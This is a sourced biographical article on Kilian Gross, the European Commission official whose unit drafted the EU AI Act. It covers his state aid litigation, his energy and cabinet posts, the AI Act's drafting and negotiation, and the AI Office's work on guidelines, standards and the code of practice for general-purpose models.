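# Kilian Gross: the European Commission official whose unit drafted the EU AI Act

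## Who Kilian Gross is, and his posts before AI policy

Kilian Gross is a German lawyer who has worked at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, since 1999. He is Director for Enabling and Emerging Technologies in the Commission's digital department, a post that covers chips, supercomputers and quantum technology. The European Commission's *Daily News* (2025) announced the appointment on 25 November 2025. He is known mostly for his previous job, which he began in January 2020, as head of the unit that drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU law that sets rules for artificial intelligence according to risk.

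Gross worked for twenty years on value added tax, state subsidies, energy policy, fraud and the Commission's own staff before he moved to AI, first as a lawyer and then as a manager and political adviser. His personal contribution in these jobs is hard to establish, because Commission officials work collectively and rarely sign what they write. Court cases are a partial exception, since a judgment names the lawyers on each side.

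### The Commission's ranks

The commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission and act together as the College. They are politicians with fixed terms. Career officials staff the departments below them, called directorates-general or DGs. A director-general and deputies run the energy department, DG ENER, which answers to a commissioner, according to the European Commission's list. Each DG is divided into directorates, each led by a director, and each directorate is divided into units, each led by a head of unit. Unit A/1, for example, is the first unit of directorate A. Gross now works in the digital department, DG CNECT (Communications Networks, Content and Technology). A head of unit is a middle manager. Directors rank one step higher, and the College appoints them, as it did for the energy and regional policy posts reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *College Meeting*.

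Two other parts of the Commission matter for Gross's career, the cabinets and the Legal Service. Each commissioner has a cabinet, a small personal staff of political advisers who follow the departments' work and deal with the other cabinets before the College meets. The Legal Service is a separate department with its own director-general and directors for particular fields of law, including one for financial services, fundamental freedoms and intellectual property (Agence Europe, *Mr de Gregorio Merino and Mr Klement appointed Directors-General of Legal Service*, 2025). Its lawyers advise on drafts and represent the Commission in court, where they are called agents. The Brussels School of Competition's *Antonios Bouchagiar* describes a current member of the state aid team who regularly litigates before the EU courts in Luxembourg on subsidies to banks, airlines, farms and other recipients.

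None of these people can pass a law. Officials in a unit write a draft, other departments comment on it, and the College adopts it as the Commission's proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend the text and either adopt it or let it lapse. Biographies of Gross do not always describe these roles accurately. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker's page from a brain-research summit, correctly states that he "drafted with his team the proposal for the AI Act". The OECD's *Kilian Gross* states that his unit "has proposed a legal framework", which only the College can do.

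### From company lawyer to the Legal Service

Gross began as an in-house lawyer working mainly on competition law, according to Digital SME, a European association of small technology companies. Its account of his career is the fullest published, but it does not name his employer. The European Commission says this work was in the German private sector and that he joined the Commission in 1999. His speaker biographies omit that date, but it fits the "more than 25 years" of service reported in MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). The biographies, including *CV of Kilian Gross* from ZEW, a German economic research institute, share whole sentences, so they probably come from one text that he or his office supplied. They are good evidence for titles and dates, but their agreement with one another adds little to that evidence.

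His first Commission post was in the Legal Service, where he worked mainly on tax and later on state aid, the EU's term for government subsidies to companies. Judgments from 2002 onwards name a "K. Gross" among the Commission's agents. It is fairly safe to infer that this is Kilian Gross, because the cases concern Germany, move from tax to state aid, start soon after 1999, and thin out after he left the Legal Service in 2010.

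As a new recruit, Gross represented the Commission in tax cases. Germany exempted its state universities' paid research from value added tax, and in July 2000 the Commission sued, with G. Wilms and K. Gross acting for it. Germany objected that the Commission's formal warning, called a reasoned opinion, was only seven sentences long. It also argued that contract research is so closely related to teaching that the exemption for university education covers it. The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Commission v Germany* (2002). Because Germany had never answered the Commission's first letter, it had little ground to complain that the reasoned opinion merely repeated it. The judges also observed that many universities prepare students for a profession without doing paid research. The court also recorded that K. Gross spoke for the Commission at a hearing on 28 June 2001, in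 a case between a Berlin home-care company and its tax office.

### Commission v Freistaat Sachsen

*Commission v Freistaat Sachsen*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2008, is the most informative case about his work as a litigator because K. Gross was the Commission's only named agent. Colleagues and superiors presumably contributed to the pleadings.

EU law forbids subsidies that distort competition between member states unless the Commission finds them compatible with the common market. A government planning a subsidy has to notify the Commission and wait for its decision. Saxony (Freistaat Sachsen), a state in eastern Germany, gave grants to small and medium-sized firms under a scheme that the Commission had first approved after a notification in 1992. Germany notified the Commission of a new version in a letter that arrived on 3 January 2001. Nine days later the Commission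 adopted Regulation 70/2001, which set new criteria for aid to such firms. The regulation entered into force on 2 February, before the Commission had decided on the Saxon scheme. Agence Europe's *Court of First Instance considers certain German aid schemes condemned by Commission* noted that Germany had sent its notification just before the old framework expired.

The new regulation allowed aid of up to 50% of the cost of consultancy and similar services, and covered only a firm's first appearance at a given trade fair. Saxony wanted to pay between 50% and 80%, depending on the programme and the area, and to support up to three appearances. In September 2002 the Commission applied the new criteria to four parts of the scheme: coaching, trade fairs, cooperation between firms, and design. It found aid above the limits incompatible with the common market and ruled out subsidies for running costs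 in the cooperation programme.

Saxony went to the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court, and won in May 2007. The court held that the Commission should have judged the scheme by the rules in force when the notification arrived, because otherwise the Commission could choose which rules applied by choosing when to decide. The Commission had announced that it would assess unlawful aid, meaning aid that a government pays out without waiting for approval, under the rules in force at the time of payment. The judges also pointed out that a government expecting stricter rules would then do better to pay first and skip the notification.

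On appeal the Commission argued that it had not applied the regulation retroactively, because a new rule of EU law applies from its entry into force to ongoing situations, including plans awaiting approval. It said that notification is a duty on the member state which has only procedural effects and creates no rights, and that the Commission examines the aid rather than the letter announcing it. Aid counts as authorised if the Commission takes no decision within two months of a complete notification, which was awkward for this argument. The Commission called this a procedural time limit and pointed out that it could still act after the two months, once the government gave notice that it was going ahead. It added that Germany had taken part in the work on the new regulation and knew what was coming. It also argued that an earlier judgment on steel subsidies, on which the lower court had relied,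 concerned unlawful aid and a peculiar set of steel rules.

Saxony replied that a notification does much more than inform the Commission. It also puts the Commission under obligations and starts a time limit with serious legal consequences, so a government may legitimately expect the Commission to use the criteria in force on the day of notification. Saxony also stressed incentives, arguing that governments that obey the procedure should not fare worse than those that ignore it. But it wanted new rules to apply at once if they were more favourable to the member state. This is hard to reconcile with an argument from legal certainty, since the state would get whichever rules suited it better.

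The Court of Justice sided with the Commission. Under settled principles, new rules apply immediately to the future effects of an existing situation, but substantive rules do not normally apply to situations from before their entry into force. The outcome therefore depended on whether notification settles the legal position, and the judges held that it does not. The obligation to examine a notification "as soon as it is received" requires diligence but does not fix the applicable law. The Commission must therefore apply the rules in force when it decides, and the judges thought those rules would generally also be better suited to the state of competition.

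They answered the argument about incentives by pointing out that governments cannot easily predict the details of a rule change, and that a government that pays unlawful aid risks having to recover it and compensate for the damage. The asymmetry Saxony complained about remains, but a government is unlikely to gain by exploiting it. The Court added the condition that, if the rules change in substance during the procedure, the Commission must invite the interested parties to comment on the new ones. The Commission had done so in this case.

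The Court set aside the 2007 judgment without ruling on the Commission's fallback argument that the German notification had been incomplete. It sent the case back because the lower court had never examined two of Saxony's other complaints, which required findings of fact. Saxony argued that the Commission had applied the regulation mechanically instead of using its discretion, and had not shown any distortion of competition. The lower court, by then called the General Court, dismissed the action in *Freistaat Sachsen (Germany) v European Commission* (2011) and ordered Saxony to pay the costs. It agreed that the Commission keeps some discretion outside the regulation, but found that general references to Saxony's difficult economy could not justify higher rates of aid.

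That last judgment lists K. Gross first among three agents, although he had moved to the energy department before the hearing in June 2010. He had presumably worked on the earlier written pleadings. An agent's name in a judgment is therefore evidence that he worked on the case, but not that he argued it in court.

He was also on the losing side in a case about aid to the Biria group, a bicycle manufacturer. The Commission had ordered Germany to recover the aid and had calculated the amount by adding risk premiums to a reference interest rate. For one investment it added 4 percentage points because the firm was in difficulty, 4 more because there was no collateral and 2 because other creditors ranked ahead. K. Gross and T. Scharf defended the decision with a study of market rates that supported premiums of this size. The General Court (2010) accepted that the study put the figures in perspective,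 but it annulled the whole decision because the decision had not mentioned the study and the Commission could not supply its reasons afterwards in court. K. Gross was also one of three agents for the Commission in a third state aid case, which concerned €350 million of public money for a new runway at Leipzig-Halle Airport, where the parcel company DHL was moving its European hub. The Commission had approved the runway funding as aid but rejected guarantees that protected DHL against business risks. The airport and its public owners challenged part of the decision, disputing whether building airport infrastructure counts as an economic activity. The General Court rejected the challenge in *Freistaat Sachsen and Land Sachsen-Anhalt* (2011).

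### Energy policy and the Oettinger cabinet

In February 2010 Gross left litigation for DG ENER, where he became deputy head, and for a time acting head, of unit A/1. The unit handled general policy coordination, planning and legal questions. According to Digital SME's biography of Gross, during his years there the unit prepared the Energy Roadmap 2050, a strategy paper on decarbonising Europe's energy supply by mid-century, and the framework for energy policy up to 2030. Digital SME credits Gross himself with setting up and managing a legal team inside the unit.

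Mechtild Wörsdörfer, now a deputy director-general for energy, was head of unit for the 2030 framework until she became a director in 2014, according to a conference biography, *Mechtild Wörsdörfer*. If she headed unit A/1, which seems likely, her promotion may have left Gross, the deputy, in charge as acting head.

In November 2015 Gross joined the cabinet of Günther Oettinger, a German Christian Democrat and former premier of Baden-Württemberg. Knowledge4Innovation's *Günther H. Oettinger* dates Oettinger's term as energy commissioner from February 2010 to October 2014, so he had been politically responsible for DG ENER during most of Gross's time there. By 2015 Oettinger held the digital portfolio, and Gross worked on research, the data economy, e-commerce, innovation and infringement procedures against member states that break EU law. This was Gross's first work on digital policy, and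 it lasted little more than a year.

In January 2017 Oettinger took over the budget and human resources portfolio, and Gross, his adviser, began to follow the Commission's personnel department and OLAF, the European Anti-Fraud Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In a later appointment notice, the Commission credited Gross with guiding the delivery of the revised regulation that governs OLAF and the Commission's anti-fraud strategy. Such notices tend to be generous, and the word "guiding" doesn't show whether he wrote, negotiated or only supervised the work. Cabinet members usually steer a file politically while the department drafts it.

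Oettinger's term ended in 2019. On 16 January 2020 Gross returned to digital policy, this time in a department, as head of unit A/2 in DG CNECT.

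## Drafting and negotiating the AI Act, 2020 to 2024

AI was only part of unit A/2's work when Gross took over. The unit's field was still "Technologies and Systems for Digitizing Industry", according to an early speaker's page at ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. It ran the EU's strategy for digitising industry, set up a network of centres that help companies adopt new technology, and managed research projects. It was also preparing the Commission's proposal on AI. The Commission later renamed the unit "Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination".

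The previous head of unit A/2 seems to have been Max Lemke, a mathematician and computer scientist who still represented it in June 2019, when he gave the talk *Towards Business Ecosystems* (2019). Lemke had helped develop the EU's first AI strategy, according to the conference biography *Max Lemke*. It is unclear who led the unit between that talk and Gross's arrival.

Gross's direct superior was Lucilla Sioli, an economist. She was already director for AI and digital industry in 2019, according to her SXSW festival biography, *Lucilla Sioli*. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, shared political responsibility for AI, according to Niklas and Dencik's *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Gabriele Mazzini, the team leader for the AI Act in DG CNECT, was the lawyer who worked most closely on the text.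 He had worked on AI at the Commission since 2017.

### The White Paper of February 2020

On 19 February 2020, 34 days after Gross started, the Commission published a white paper on AI that set out options for a future law and invited comments on them. ZEW's CV of Gross lists the white paper as his unit's work. That is probably correct, but his own contribution is unclear because a nearly complete draft existed before he arrived.

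Journalists obtained that draft, which dated from December 2019. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'* describes the five options in it: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, special rules for public authorities and facial recognition, binding requirements for high-risk applications only, changes to the existing laws on safety and liability, and a system of public oversight. The Commission's drafters thought a combination of the last three was most likely. The Commission had therefore written down the basic idea of the AI Act, to put binding duties on risky uses and leave most others alone, before Gross took the job.

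A second version was dated 21 January 2020, his sixth day in office. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* compared it with the December draft. The December draft had included a possible ban on facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years. The January draft dropped that idea, along with specific duties for public administrations, and added a warning that the rules should not burden small companies too much. It also narrowed the definition of high risk to applications that both belonged to a sensitive sector, such as health care or policing, and threatened serious harm, whereas the December draft had required only one of these conditions.

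Gross may have approved some of these edits, but he is unlikely to have come up with them within a few days. The ban had weak support in any case. A person familiar with the earlier draft told the Irish Times that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed it (*EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*). Mazzini has a better claim to authorship, since he was there throughout and European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini* names him as a co-author of the White Paper. Gross probably steered the text through its last month of editing and ran the consultation that followed.

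### From the consultation to the proposal

The consultation ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 responses, according to Science|Business' *Opinion almost equally divided*. Companies, public authorities, civil society groups, academics and individual citizens took part. About 90% of participants feared that AI could violate fundamental rights, according to Wahl's *Commission*, a summary for a criminal law journal. They agreed much less about the remedy, with some 42% wanting new legislation. While 42.5% wanted to limit new rules to high-risk applications, 30.6% were sceptical of that limit. Respondents rated skills highest among the White Paper's plans for promoting AI, ahead of research, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*.

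The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, later described stakeholders as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". This generous reading of the figures is defensible if respondents who wanted to amend existing laws count as supporters of intervention, but the responses gave no clear mandate for a new regulation.

Politicians had already decided that the EU would regulate AI when Gross's unit began drafting, and the unit had to work out how. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she became Commission president in 2019. In an interview with Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini also dates the decision to regulate to 2019. In October 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution with its own draft regulation attached, and the heads of state and government asked the Commission to determine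 clearly which applications count as high-risk.

The College adopted the proposal on 21 April 2021. Sources differ on who its main drafter was. EBRAINS credits Gross and his team, while CERRE's *Gabriele Mazzini* calls Mazzini its "architect and lead author". The two descriptions are compatible if Mazzini designed the text and wrote much of it, while Gross directed the work and was responsible for it within the Commission, but both come from speaker biographies.

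On the same day the Commission published an updated Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint programme with the member states that, unlike the AI Act, creates no legal duties for companies. The first plan, from December 2018, covered investment, access to data, talent and trust, and asked governments to write national AI strategies. The second was meant to get them to carry out those strategies and spend their money in compatible ways. Gross summarised its aims on slides for the European Parliament as "Accelerate investments", "Act on strategies" and "Align policy" (Gross (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, the EU data strategy and the Digital Compass*). His unit then had to oversee the plan while following the negotiations on the AI Act.

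### How the proposal treats a CV-screening tool

The proposal sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses are legal, but the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must first meet detailed requirements. A third group, which includes chatbots, only has to be transparent, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems face no new obligations. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss during the negotiations, estimates in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* that the bans affect less than 1% of AI systems and the high-risk rules between 5% and 15%.

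The drafters took the procedures for high-risk systems from EU product safety laws, which cover products such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. These laws set general safety goals and leave technical detail to standards bodies. The manufacturer checks the product against the goals, sometimes with an outside inspector, and then attaches the CE mark that allows it to be sold throughout the EU. National authorities can inspect products already on the market and order their withdrawal.

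Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Its classification depends on its intended purpose. An annex to the proposal lists systems for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*). The tool is therefore high-risk, however simple its algorithm, provided it counts as AI. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, explains that recruitment systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*) and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or certain age groups.

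Before selling the tool, the company has to

- identify the risks, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduce them;
- check its training data for gaps and bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give employers clear instructions and make it possible for a person to oversee and override the ranking;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

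Next, the company carries out a conformity assessment to verify that it has met these requirements. For recruitment tools it does this itself, with no outside inspector. The authorities presume that it complies if it has followed harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written for this purpose. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it changes the tool substantially. The employer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and supervise the tool's use.

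Parliament and Council kept this procedure but added an exemption for systems that fall under a listed use and do not materially influence decisions. A tool that ranks candidates is unlikely to qualify, and the European Commission has since treated the screening of apprentices' CVs as a high-risk use to which no exception applies. The legislators also gave rejected applicants the right to complain to an authority and to ask for an explanation of the decision, neither of which was in the proposal.

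Product safety law was an unusual basis for protecting fundamental rights, and Zenner points out that the standards bodies had little experience with such rights. A laboratory can test whether a toy breaks into pieces small enough for a child to swallow, but no equally settled test exists for whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. The reliability of a self-assessment of fairness is therefore limited by the standards it uses.

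### Gross's defence of the proposal

On 5 May 2021, two weeks after publication, Gross defended the proposal in an online debate hosted by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation and summarised in *Event Recap* (Mueller, 2021). Gross said that "about 80 to 85 percent of AI does not need significant regulation". He argued that the rest did because AI systems are opaque, hard to predict and explain, and dependent on large amounts of data, which makes it difficult for people to enforce their rights. He said people should have the same protection against an algorithm as they have in the analogue world. He also defended a single law for all sectors, arguing that separate national or industry rules would split the European market.

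His percentage roughly fits Zenner's later estimate, but neither man gave a calculation for his figure. His list of AI's troublesome features closely resembles the one member states had adopted in October 2020, so he was presenting an agreed position more than a personal theory.

He also described the law's aim as trustworthy and ethical AI in general rather than a single market issue as such. This was a little awkward because the proposal rested mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Voss, who was on the panel, immediately used the remark to argue that his legal affairs committee should lead on the file rather than the internal market committee. Parliament eventually gave the lead jointly to the internal market and civil liberties committees instead.

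The main objection that day concerned small companies. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance said that they suffer disproportionately from compliance costs and cannot absorb large amounts of new regulation. In her view, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had been a costly nightmare for them and had increased market concentration. Svenja Hahn, a liberal MEP, wanted more room for start-ups to test products under a regulator's supervision. A firm with ten employees that makes a CV-screening tool, for example, has to produce the same kinds of documentation as a multinational.

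Gross replied that the law would streamline the requirements for developers and clarify who is liable. He said small companies would also gain a competitive advantage because they could present their products as certifiably trustworthy. He conceded that the Commission did not want to send the message that AI is too risky to pursue. The argument about streamlining is reasonable, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than 27. The argument about trust is weaker. All high-risk systems must carry the CE mark, including those of large competitors, so the mark can't set a small firm apart from them. It might help a small firm win over customers who would otherwise avoid an unknown supplier, but nobody on the panel offered evidence of that.

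Mazzini later came closer to the critics' view. He told Spence that compliance costs could be prohibitive for start-ups, especially while harmonised standards were missing. A French MEP quoted him as saying that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high" (Androuët (2024), in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*). He largely blamed Parliament and Council, which in his view kept adding obligations, but he also thought the Act was perhaps too broad.

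Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft raised a narrower point in the same debate. She doubted that any data set could be "error-free" and "complete", as the proposal required. The legislators accepted the criticism, and the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

Gross took the same position in the autumn. In his slides of 30 September 2021, apparently for Parliament's special committee on AI, he promised "Light but effective requirements".

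### Parliament, Council and general-purpose models

Commission officials take part in negotiations on a law, although the Commission has no vote on it. They explain the proposal to national experts in the Council and to MEPs, suggest wording, and attend the trilogues, the closed meetings in which Parliament and Council settle their differences. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, and at first reading the Council can amend one against the Commission's will only by unanimity. Gross's unit supplied much of the staff for this work. Tatjana Evas, one of its legal officers, belonged to the Commission's "drafting and negotiating team" and dealt with technical requirements, standards and conformity assessment, according to Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas*. Gross's own biographies mostly state that the unit "followed" the negotiations, which seems to understate its role. Because trilogues are confidential,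 it is hard to trace any particular compromise to him. During part of this time he also led the legal team for the Chips Act.

The Council's experts discussed the proposal at eight meetings between July and November 2021, and 18 member states sent written comments. The resulting draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), narrowed the definition of AI to keep ordinary software out, excluded national security, and extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. It also added insurance to the high-risk list and removed police crime analytics from it.

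The same draft contained the first article on general-purpose AI. The Commission had based its proposal on the intended purpose of each AI system, but a model that can write poems, translate contracts and summarise CVs has no single intended purpose. Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, therefore concluded that putting such a system on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

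This protected the developers of large models by leaving the legal duties to their customers. Zenner illustrates the problem with a recruitment system that the software company SAP builds on an OpenAI model and sells to the city of Hamburg. Under the original design, SAP would have the provider's duties, Hamburg would have the user's, and OpenAI would have none, although only OpenAI knows how it trained the model. SAP could hardly document the data behind its product without OpenAI's help, and could be fined if it failed. Zenner adds that the arrangement would have favoured large American companies over their European customers.

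The Council changed course within about a year. Its common position of December 2022 imposed some requirements on general-purpose systems but left the details to later implementing acts, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023) explains. In September 2022, ten industry associations led by the software lobby BSA (2022) had urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act and regulate only risky uses.

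ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 came too late to explain the Council's change of mind, but it did influence Parliament. New AI systems had prompted the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, to take up the subject, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, and some MEPs wanted a separate law. The lead committees approved their report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Parliament also pushed through a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for health and safety. Mazzini considers this ban too rigid, because data protection law already limits profiling and the technology might help some students.

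The negotiators made progress on these models, which they then called foundation models, at a trilogue on 24 October 2023 and reached a political agreement on 9 December. The final Act sets two levels of duties for developers of GPAI models. All developers must write technical documentation and give the companies that build on their models the information they need, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society, must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Zenner listed eleven models that would probably have qualified in 2023, none of them developed by an EU company.

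These rules depart from the Commission's original principle. The amount of computation is a rough measure of a model's capability, but capability is a poor guide to whether someone will use the model to rank job applicants or to write birthday cards. The legislators left the risk levels for AI systems largely intact and put the GPAI rules in a separate chapter. The result is an improvement for the CV-screening company, which still has the high-risk duties but can now demand documentation from the developer of the underlying model.

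Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The institutions signed it in June, according to Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), and it entered into force in August.

Gross discussed the new rules on 24 April 2024 at a ZEW lunch debate in the Brussels office of the state of Baden-Württemberg. ZEW's *Artificial Intelligence Needs to Be Secure* reports that the debate dealt with adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The Act requires such tests for models with systemic risk but does not describe them in detail. Dominik Rehse, an economist at ZEW, wanted independent testers to do the work and developers to pay for it. He argued that developers would then have a reason to make their models safer beforehand, because testing costs more when testers find more errors. Olga Nowicka of OpenAI replied that the rules should leave room for technical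 change and protect company secrets. She mentioned that testing GPT-4 had taken six months.

Gross admitted that the Act was abstract, but said the Commission had clear ideas about how to apply it. The planned AI Office would be able to order adversarial tests, evaluate the results and possibly demand direct access to a model. He also wanted civil society groups to have a say in the details. In ZEW's account, he did not take up Rehse's proposal that developers pay for outside testers.

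## Applying the AI Act from the AI Office, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act required the Commission to help 27 countries apply the rules on AI systems in the same way, and to supervise the developers of GPAI models itself. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, does both. The Commission formed it in 2024 out of directorate A of DG CNECT, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported, and Gross's director, Lucilla Sioli, became its head. Kroet (2024) put the planned staff at 140, of whom the Commission still had to recruit some 80.

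Gross continued to head unit A/2, which became the Office's "Regulation and Compliance" unit. His IAPP speaker page for a data protection congress gives 16 June 2024 as the start date of this post. According to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), policy coordination, which had been part of the unit's old name, went to a unit under Małgorzata Nikowska.

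He later also became deputy director of the Office, while remaining head of the unit. The date of this promotion is uncertain. His own slides from around the end of 2024 give only the title of head of unit, while Bitkom's *Workshop European Commission* lists him with both titles for an event on 17 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* that DG CNECT planned a reorganisation for 1 July 2025 to strengthen its AI teams, among others. He may have been promoted then, but this is a guess.

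### The division of work with the AI Safety unit

According to a May 2025 vacancy notice (European Commission, 2025), unit A/2 prepared guidance and implementing legislation and ran the secretariat of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. It also followed the work on technical standards and managed two services for companies: the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for complying early, and a help desk. It shared responsibility for the GPAI rules with unit A/3, "Artificial Intelligence Safety".

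Unit A/3 oversees the evaluation and testing of GPAI models, particularly those with systemic risk, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). For example, A/3 would test a newly released model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Unit A/2 facilitated the code of practice and handled much of the legal work. Gross should therefore not get credit for the Office's technical work on advanced models.

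The division was probably less clear in practice, because A/3, the safety unit, had no permanent head during Gross's time there. Table.Media relayed a report that Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, would take the post, but the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the choice on 19 December, more than three weeks after the Commission had announced Gross's next job. As deputy director, Gross may have helped manage the unit during those eighteen months, although nothing published confirms this.

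### Guidelines and implementing acts

The Commission's guidelines explain how it reads the law. They do not bind the courts, but national authorities and companies tend to follow them. The Commission published two sets in February 2025, the month the Act's first bans took effect. According to the Commission, one set explains the bans with practical examples and the other explains which software counts as an AI system. A company that sells a CV-screening tool has to start with the second set, because the Act imposes no duties for software outside the definition.

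A third set followed in July 2025, shortly before the GPAI duties began to apply. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, it was meant to clarify when a model counts as general-purpose, when it has systemic risk, and who its provider is. The last point matters to companies that modify somebody else's model and do not know whether they have taken on the developer's duties.

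The guidelines on high-risk systems were late. The Act required those on classification by February 2026, but the consultation on high-risk classification was still open in July 2026, according to iubenda's *AI Omnibus adopted* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) listed about a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, covering the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, the duties of providers and users, the reporting of serious incidents, and the overlap with data protection law. This was most of what the CV-screening company needed, and its duties were due to start in less than nine months.

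The unit seems to have worked through the guidelines in the order the rules took effect, which is a sensible way to use a small staff. But the high-risk rules require the most preparation, and under this schedule the companies subject to them got their guidance last.

Implementing and delegated acts, unlike guidelines, are binding. The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform details for applying a law, after a committee of member states has given its opinion. It uses delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can object. In March 2025 the Commission adopted an implementing act setting up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office on GPAI models.

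Another implementing act was to set common rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under an authority's supervision. The Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026. Gross presented a timetable for the common rules in *A Europe's vision for AI*. A group of national experts would first meet on 5 December 2024, a two-year support project would start in January 2025, consultations would run through the first half of the year, and the Commission would adopt the implementing act in the third quarter. There is no sign that the Commission adopted it by then, and the legislators later postponed the deadline for the sandboxes.

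### Harmonised standards

The Commission relies on the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards at its request. Committees made up largely of industry experts draft them. Unit A/2 could comment, explain the law and press for faster work. Tatjana Evas, the legal officer who had negotiated the technical requirements, handled the technical work with the standards bodies, according to Lexxion.

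The Commission had originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In November it said that the lack of standards could jeopardise the high-risk rules, as could delays in appointing national authorities and outside inspection bodies. Without a standard, the CV-screening company can still comply, but it has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "suitable" and then persuade an authority that it chose well. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this. Small companies had complained about this kind of cost in 2021, when Gross told them that the law would streamline their obligations.

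Gross bears limited responsibility for the delay, since his unit did not write the standards. The delay is due more to the original proposal, which made the system depend on them.

### The code of practice for GPAI models

The Act gives little detail on how GPAI developers should carry out their duties, and the code of practice fills this in. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI developers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

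Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Gross's unit organised the process. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

Technology firms complained that the code would restrict innovation, while publishers and other rights-holders feared that it conflicted with copyright law. In the week of publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the GPAI duties and the high-risk rules, Kroet reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*.

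Civil society groups had nearly the opposite complaint. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records accusations that the AI Office and the code's drafters gave American technology companies privileged access. Other groups approved of the open process but could not keep up with its speed and technical detail. Some critics thought the draft had weakened protections for fundamental rights.

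The Commission replied mainly that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that proved compliance by other means. According to the European Commission, it and the AI Board then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission also stressed how many people had taken part. That number is a fair answer to the charge that the process was closed, but not to the complaint about privileged access, since a thousand participants can all submit comments while only a few also get meetings.

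The Commission did not pause the duties for GPAI models, which applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed enforcement by a year for new models and by two years for models already on the market. Most of the large developers signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Google warned that the code risked slowing down AI in Europe. Meta refused. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is a good result for a voluntary document, though it shows only that companies preferred the code to the alternatives.

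### Hiring

The AI Office had trouble finding staff throughout Gross's time there. In autumn 2025 it employed just over 125 people and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant, although applications had closed the previous December. Transformer blamed low pay, hiring procedures that took months, the rule that staff must be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. These are good salaries for a lawyer or an academic, but engineers at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million.

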